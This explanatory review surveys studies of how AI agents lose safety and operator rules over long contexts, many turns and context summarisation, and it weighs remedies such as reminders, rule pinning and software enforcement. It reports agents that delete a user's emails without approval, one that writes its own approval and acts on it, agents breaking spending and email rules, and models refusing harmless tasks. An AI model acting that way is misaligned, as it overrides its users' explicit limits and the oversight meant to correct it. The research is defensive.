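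### From formatting rules to safety rules

Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them exactly and because they don't overlap with safety training. The paper calls them structurally identical to rules such as "never reveal credentials", but leaves open whether prohibitions like that one would weaken at the same rate. Its conclusion still claims that a model that refuses a prohibited action at turn 1 complies by turn 11, although no trial tested this.

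A rule against bullet points may fail more often than a ban on revealing a password. A model's habit of using bullet points works against the first rule in every long reply, whereas the ban matters only when the work involves a password. Developers also train models to protect secrets, so the ban doesn't rely on the context alone. But a leaked password can do serious harm, unlike a bulleted list, so even a much lower failure rate could matter.

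The results are probably most informative about rules that an operator has invented, such as a ban on naming a certain supplier, because the model hasn't been trained to follow those specific rules. Even for these rules, the test was unusual because the model read them in a file during the conversation, although the abstract describes them as system-prompt instructions. A model may give such a file less authority than its system prompt.

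### Refusals in padded agent tasks

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested trained refusals in much longer contexts. They used tasks from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks and similar harmless ones in which an agent works with simulated tools. They chose the easiest versions, which include detailed instructions and a hint about the first tool to call. They padded these tasks with up to 200,000 tokens, and with 800,000 in one case, while LongSafety, a 2025 safety test they mention, uses inputs of only about 5,000 tokens.

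The main results use random tokens placed after the task, so the model has to look back past all of them to find it. In ordinary sessions, the latest request usually comes at the end. When Hadeliya and colleagues put the padding before the task, performance fell more slowly for the two models they tested this way, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. The type of padding also mattered on harmful tasks, where GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks.

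The four models behaved very differently:

| Model | Harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | Severe drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, zero at 200,000 | Fell from about 80 percent |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Score fell from 80 to 40 percent at 200,000 tokens | Rose from about 5 to about 40 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Score fell by 10 points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the end of the window |
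| GPT-5 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further | Stayed very high |

The paper's abstract says Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell to about 10 percent at 200,000 tokens, but the main text says it halved, which would be about 40 percent. The paper also reports a DeepSeek score with 200,000 tokens of padding, which is more than the 128,000-token window it lists for the model.

Grok 4 Fast, which has an advertised window of two million tokens, is one of the clearest examples of an agent whose performance collapses near 100,000. But GPT-4.1-nano's performance declined gradually, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell only slightly. When random text follows the task, the collapse may also have more to do with finding the task than with reasoning about it.

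### Why a refusal rate can mislead

A lower refusal rate in long contexts does not necessarily mean that a model does more harm, because the model may also have become less able to complete tasks. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests when the context is short and carries out the other 20. With a long context, it refuses 10 and produces useless output for the other 90. Its refusal rate has fallen by 70 percentage points, but it does less harm because it no longer carries out any of the requests.

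If $r$ is the share of harmful tasks that a model refuses and $q$ is its average score on those it attempts, its overall score on harmful tasks is roughly

$$H \approx (1 - r)\,q$$

For GPT-4.1-nano, refusals rose from about 5 to 40 percent, so the share of tasks it attempted fell from about 95 to 60 percent. If its score on the tasks it attempted halved, as it did on harmless ones, $H$ should fall to about 32 percent of its original value, which is close to the drop to about a third that Hadeliya and colleagues report. More refusals and less competence are therefore enough to explain the drop, though the formula ignores the partial credit a model can earn before it refuses.

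The calculation doesn't explain why the model refused more often. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the refusals had a cause other than safety training. A model that has lost track of its task may respond that it can't help, and the judge, which is also a language model, may count this as a refusal. Some models with strict safeguards, including Grok 4 Fast, also refused harmless tasks.

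A refusal can also come too late, after the agent has done part of the task, as when it searches for private information and then declines to publish it. In a small share of cases, the agent called at least one tool before it declined. This share was larger in long contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

The most worrying result would be a model that refuses less often as the context grows but still works well. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to this. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks, while remaining competent on harmless ones. The changes were small, and the evidence comes from a single older model.

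### Many turns in a short context

A long conversation usually has many turns and many tokens. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by splitting complete instructions into small pieces. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. The model gets either the whole problem in one message or one piece per turn from a simulated user.

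Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average scores were 39 percent lower when the information came over several turns. When models got the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1 percent of their usual score, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. Length doesn't explain it either, because every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens and most fitted within 8,000, according to the version published in 2026.

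The models mainly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs scored 16 percent lower than with the full instruction, but the gap between good and bad more than doubled. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o's gap was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. The instructions were unusually complex, so the jump at two messages may be smaller for simpler ones.

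The models often guessed at details the user hadn't given yet, proposed a full solution too early, and then kept building on it. Repeating all the earlier information at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to only 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it received the full instruction at once. The repeated information put everything the model needed close by, but its own wrong attempts were still in the context.

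Newer models do slightly better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss fell from 39 to 33 percent when the test was updated with models from GPT-5 onward. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. The test compares spreading information over several messages with giving the same information in one, although the article's headline attributes the loss to chatting "too long".

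Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models perform worse in these conversations because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. Their method for correcting these misreadings made the decline considerably smaller in a range of models.

These experiments on split instructions show that a model can become much less reliable over a few turns while its context is still nearly empty, though none of them measured refusals or obedience to safety rules. The failures that OpenAI described in 2025 could have arisen in the same way, and a larger or better-used context window might not prevent them. OpenAI gave the length of those conversations only as "many messages".

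## Where safety instructions are placed and how they survive summarising

Operators often can't keep a session short, but they can choose where to put their rules in the context and how often to repeat them. They can also have software enforce a rule, so that less depends on the model. These choices matter most when the context fills up and the software replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit the rules.

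### Role and position

The software labels each message in the context with a role, such as operator, user or tool, and developers train models to give some roles priority. OpenAI's models, for example, are meant to put the operator's instructions ahead of the user's. A system prompt normally comes first in the context, but its authority comes from its role rather than its position. Position separately affects how well a model uses a passage, whoever wrote it.

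If an operator copies a rule from the system prompt into the latest user message, the copy is closer to the model's reply but may have less authority than the original.

A message's role can also determine whether a rule survives compaction, because some agent software keeps the system prompt word for word and summarises the rest. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave three models the same company rules through different channels, compacted the history and then asked for something the rules forbade. Compaction raised the rate of violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, by 45 when it came from a stored memory and by 33 when it came from a tool. It made no difference when the rule was in the system prompt. The system prompt was the only channel the software left intact, so this result doesn't show that the models respected it more.

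A system prompt can also be lost without compaction. One way of sending the operator's instructions in OpenAI's API applies them only to the current response, so software that continues an earlier conversation has to send them again.

### At the start, at the end or at both ends

Putting the rules only at the start is the simplest option, but they get further from the reply with every turn. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this placement with histories of about 100,000 tokens. They added a rule to the user's first message, such as never including the user's name in a reply. At the end of the history, GPT-OSS-120B had to choose between a reply that followed the rule and one that broke it. In another version, they replaced the history with a short summary and put the rule after it.

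The table shows how often the model chose the response that followed the rule, in percent. Guessing would score 50.

| Kind of history | No rule | Rule in the first message | Short summary, then the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent work with tools | 46.1 | 65.1 | 98.4 |
| Online research | 49.1 | 70.7 | 96.0 |
| Chats | 51.2 | 59.2 | 94.4 |

Placing a rule at the start of the long history raised compliance by only 8 to 22 points. It made almost no difference for two smaller models tested on the tool histories. Compliance rose from 44.5 to 45.7 percent for Qwen3-30B and from 37.9 to 39.3 percent for Gemma 4 E4B. The last column shows that GPT-OSS-120B could follow the rules, but it doesn't separate the effect of position from that of length, because the context was also more than a hundred times shorter.

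Putting the safety instructions only at the end of the context keeps them close to the reply, but each new message comes after them, so the software has to move them back to the end every turn. The model also can't take the instructions into account when it processes the documents, because a token can attend only to earlier tokens.

Placing the rules at both ends avoids this problem but adds some repetition. MacCallum and Lee (2025) recommend it for prompts with a long context in *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, OpenAI's advice for developers, which draws on internal tests of the GPT-4.1 family. If the instructions appear only once, the guide recommends putting them before the context. PromptHub's *The Complete Guide to GPT-4.1* reports the opposite preference, while *How to Master GPT-4.1 Prompts* agrees with OpenAI.

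According to PromptHub, Anthropic advises putting long documents at the top of the prompt and the question at the end. PromptHub doesn't say which Claude models this advice was based on. OpenAI's recommendation is about instructions and Anthropic's is about the question, so a prompt can follow both by putting the rules first, then the documents, then the question and a copy of the rules.

Both recommendations concern a single long prompt, so they are weak evidence about a rule that has to hold for a hundred turns. The closest support from the experiments described earlier is that models recovered when a maths problem placed in the middle of filler was repeated at the end, but that experiment didn't test whether models keep following a rule.

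OpenAI's guidance from the GPT-5.6 period recommends starting small and adding rules only where they are needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*. One reason to keep the list short is that models in *SEQUOR* (2026), a test with conversations of up to 50 turns, had more trouble with several rules than with one, especially when the rules arrived one after another.

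### Restating rules during a session

A reminder every few turns puts the rule near the reply again without the software having to move it each time. According to the abstract of Gamage's paper, this restores compliance, but none of the study's three versions included a reminder. The paper instead gives a calculated maximum gap between reminders of 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and 10 for Mistral Large 3.

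These reminder intervals are too long for a safety rule. By roughly that point, a model's reports obeyed the ban on bullet points only half the time, so an operator who waited that long would already have seen many violations. The figure for Qwen comes from the runs without extra tools. With the cloud tools loaded, Qwen was already breaking the rule in most of its reports before the first reminder was due.

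*SEQUOR* offers indirect evidence that reminders could help. Models followed rules less well as conversations went on, but they tended to recover when new rules replaced the old ones. So models seem able to follow a newly stated rule even late in a conversation. A reminder might not have the same effect, though, because it repeats a rule instead of replacing one.

Asking a model to restate its rules before answering can make it follow fewer of them. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B in 240 conversations where the user's rules changed over time. The share of current rules the model followed fell from 88.7 percent at the first turn to 65.3 percent at the eighth. When a system prompt told it to write out the current rules before each answer, the share it followed over the whole conversation dropped by 21 points. Its lists matched the real rules only 0.3 percent of the time, because it left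 out some rules and invented others. Reciting evidence before solving a problem had helped another small model, Mistral-7B, but that evidence was fixed and the model only had to copy it.

A model can break a rule even when the rule is included in every input. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that includes rules this way, and shows one conversation in which every reply had to begin with the letter r. The system broke the rule at turn 4 and followed it at turn 10, while an ordinary chatbot broke it at both turns. A single conversation shows that such failures can happen, but it proves little else.

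A 200-token reminder every ten turns adds only 2,000 tokens over 100 turns. The side effects are harder to estimate, since there seem to be no published measurements of periodic reminders in deployed products. A model might treat a reminder as something the user has just said, or apply it where it isn't relevant.

### How a summary loses a rule

Compaction can remove a rule entirely. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow report page, and adds: "Test on the staging copy and do not touch the production database." This invented session then goes through the following steps:

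1. The agent reads files and runs tests for two hours, until the context reaches a limit set by the software, such as 80 percent of the window.
2. The software sends the history to a model and asks for a summary that will let the work continue.
3. The model writes: "Goal: make the report page load faster. Done: found the slow query; a new index on staging cut the loading time from nine seconds to one. Next: apply the index and confirm that the page is fast."
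4. The software deletes the history and keeps the system prompt and the summary.
5. The developer writes "continue", and the agent applies the index to the production database.

The summary is accurate and has enough detail for the agent to finish the job, but it leaves out the safety rule. The agent therefore hasn't disobeyed a rule in its context, and better recall of distant text wouldn't help.

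*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found similar losses in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can often work out what to build by rereading the files on disk, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. For models with million-token windows, task scores hardly changed when the researchers forced compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, so a developer who looks only at those scores could miss the lost instructions.

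### Deleted emails

Wang and colleagues recreated an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails, reportedly after compaction.

In their version, GPT-OSS-120B had to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The software compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then told the agent to continue. The agent never received approval to delete any emails.

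The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. When the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. In one of these 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

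This is a rare direct measurement of the effect of restating a rule, and the gain is large but incomplete. The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because they came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases. Only five of the summaries kept the rule.

### How many rules survive

The inbox test used one rule, so Wang and colleagues also ran a larger test with 15 rules. They call such rules side constraints, meaning instructions that affect how a task is done and can be removed without changing its goal. They put each rule in the first message of 50 long histories of each kind, compacted the histories, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the summary still contained the rule. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with all of them.

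The table shows the percentage of rules that survived. Anthropic's standard prompt calls for the current state, next steps and lessons learned. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a section for constraints and preferences.

| Summariser and prompt | Input tokens | Agent work | Research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 100,000 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 100,000 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
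| GPT-OSS-120B, Anthropic prompt | 100,000 | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Pi prompt | 100,000 | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 220,000 | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 220,000 | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's main figure, that 17 percent of rules survive, is an average across these six methods and two simpler ones that kept almost nothing. One of the simpler methods keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual words. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini lowers the average to 6 percent. One combination of model and prompt kept 98 percent of rules in research sessions but 6.7 percent in chats.

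The chat histories are an especially hard case because each one joins about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a summariser might reasonably assume that a rule from the first conversation has expired. But the rules began with "For the rest of this session", and losses were also high in the research histories, most of which were single unbroken sessions.

Rules in real tasks survived only slightly more often. Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from GitHub issues and compacted the sessions in which agents had worked on them. No compaction method kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints. Some survived only because the agent had repeated them while working.

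### Length, position and wording

In the agent histories, up to about 90 percent of the rules survived summarising at 10,000 tokens, and that share fell as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries hardly grew. With the Pi prompt, GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 530 tokens for the short histories and 630 for the long ones, so each token of summary had to cover roughly eight times as much text, which left less room for a rule stated only once.

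Rules stated late survived more often. These are the percentages for GPT-OSS-120B with the Pi prompt on agent histories:

| Length of history | Rule at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | 59 | 70 | 81 |
| 100,000 tokens | 36 | 57 | 80 |

Rules in the middle did better than rules at the start, so there is no U-shape here. Wang and colleagues think the result depends on a rule's distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the very end. The figures fit this, because halving the history helped early rules most and late ones hardly at all. Unfortunately, people tend to state their rules at the beginning.

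Wording made less difference. On agent histories, calling a rule important raised its survival from 24.4 to 38.3 percent with the Pi prompt. Adding that the rule applied for the rest of the session did not raise it further. Repeating the rule in up to ten places also helped, but the benefit levelled off at around 30.

Telling the summariser to preserve every standing rule worked better, but still not well enough. On the chats, it raised the rules' survival rate from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B.

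### Compaction without a long context

Rules can disappear in much shorter sessions too. In Chen's main test, seven models each did nine tasks three times. Each task gave the model a rule, some ordinary work and then a request that broke the rule. The models never broke a rule while the full history was in the context. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30 percent of runs. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. When given no rule at all, the models took the same action in 47 percent of runs.

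Three more judges rated 81 of the compacted runs. There were no violations in the 18 runs where most judges found that the summary had kept the rule, and the violation rate was 40 percent where most found that it had lost the rule. Chen also edited summaries for GLM-5.1 by hand. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary lacked it and never when Chen put it back. It also obeyed the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length didn't cause the violations.

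The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when it used its own summaries, but in 53 percent when it used DeepSeek's. A company that uses a cheap model for summaries may therefore make a much better agent less safe.

Compaction mostly increased violations of rules that the models had no other reason to follow. Violations rose by 50 points for company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 for actions that models often refuse anyway. The second group included deleting data from a production database, for which violations rose by 14 points. The agent in the invented example would get less protection from its training, because adding an index looks harmless.

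Chen made the summaries very short to force a choice about what to keep, so the 30 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary products. With a limit of 300 words, 88 percent of rules survived, compared with 23 percent at 15 words. But long sessions are summarised more than once, and violations rose from zero to 78 percent over four rounds.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Rules get lost in the summary, so the simplest remedy is to store them somewhere else. Chen calls this constraint pinning. The software keeps the rules in a protected list, puts them back word for word after every compaction and checks that they are there. In the main test, this reduced violations to zero in 189 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6 percent.

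Pinning used about 47 tokens per compaction and didn't make the models overcautious. In a separate test with permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, the models completed 99 percent when the rule was pinned and 90 percent when it was in an ordinary history. Pinning also worked when the relevant rule was pinned among 15 irrelevant ones.

Operators can pin their own rules in advance, but users state theirs in passing, so someone has to identify those first. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list, which the software placed after the summary. The list captured between 90 and 95 percent of the rules, and compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Reading the user messages took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

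This list can also be incomplete or out of date. The small model reads only what the user writes, so it would have missed the rules in Gamage's policy file. It adds rules and removes duplicates, but the published description doesn't mention a way to delete a rule the user has withdrawn. If the developer later approved the change to the production database, the old ban could remain on the list.

A list keeps a rule in the agent's context, but the agent may still break it. The inbox agent deleted emails in 13 sessions where the rule was still in its context.

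### Checking actions outside the conversation

Operators can enforce some rules outside the model. If an agent must not change a production database, the operator can give it an account without write access to that database, which blocks changes even if the model loses the instruction.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on robots in *SafeHarness*. A language model writes code to control a robot arm, which has to move an object without touching an obstacle. In a typical failure, the obstacle is a wine bottle that appears in the model's reasoning, but the model then plans the shortest route, straight through the bottle.

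With SafeHarness, separate software marks the obstacle's position, and the model proposes a route as a series of points. A program outside the conversation rejects any route that brings the gripper within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it. The model must replan until a route passes, and the check continues while the arm moves. A second component chooses how to grasp or release an object right beside the obstacle.

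These are the results for GPT-6 Astra in 320 simulated runs, in percent:

| Setup | Task completed | Obstacle untouched | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 34.4 | 62.5 | 30.9 |
| With stored skills | 50.0 | 34.4 | 18.8 |
| With stored skills and SafeHarness | 81.2 | 91.9 | 78.1 |

Stored skills (movements that had worked before) made the robot more capable but less safe, because it had learned them in scenes without obstacles. GPT-5.5, a newer model, left the obstacle untouched more often with the same skills, but still in only 43.8 percent of runs. In 40 trials on a real robot arm with GPT-5.5, SafeHarness raised task completion from 27.5 to 65 percent and collision-free trials from 45 to 82.5 percent.

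Xu and colleagues suggest that a rule near the start of the prompt loses influence as the robot's context grows to tens of thousands of tokens, but they didn't vary the context length to test this. The model also often restated the rule before breaking it, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. SafeHarness also helps the model plan, which is probably why more tasks succeeded. A check that only blocked movements might have made the robot safer but less useful.

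The obstacle still moved in 8.1 percent of runs. The check depends on an approximate measurement of the scene and covers only what its designers thought to measure. It also needs a rule that a program can test. Software can block an email to an outside address far more easily than it can recognise an answer that might harm someone in distress.

### What each option protects against

| Option | Protects against | Remaining weakness |
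|---|---|---|
| Start only, in the system prompt | Conflicting user instructions; loss in a summary, if the software keeps the system prompt | The model may neglect distant text |
| End only | Distance from the reply | The software has to move the rule every turn, and a user message may carry less authority |
| Both ends | Distance, while the model also reads the documents with the rule in mind | The model may see the rule and still break it |
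| Restated at intervals | Gradual drift over many turns | Violations between reminders, and earlier ones that the model can copy |
| Pinned outside the summary | Loss during compaction | Rules that nobody identified, or that no longer apply |
| Enforced by software | Forgetting and disobedience | Violations that a program can't detect |

An operator can combine these. For the production database, that would mean a rule in the system prompt, a pinned copy of anything the user adds, and an account that can't write to the database.

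No published study seems to have compared placing the same safety rule at the start, at the end and at both ends of an uncompacted input longer than 100,000 tokens, or measured reminders in inputs of that length. Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4-mini show that a summariser can preserve rules when condensing 220,000 tokens, but they don't include a comparison with the uncompacted history, because the model that answered the questions couldn't read one that long. Cost is another obstacle, since that experiment cost about 800 dollars with a small model and 300 test cases for each prompt and kind of history.
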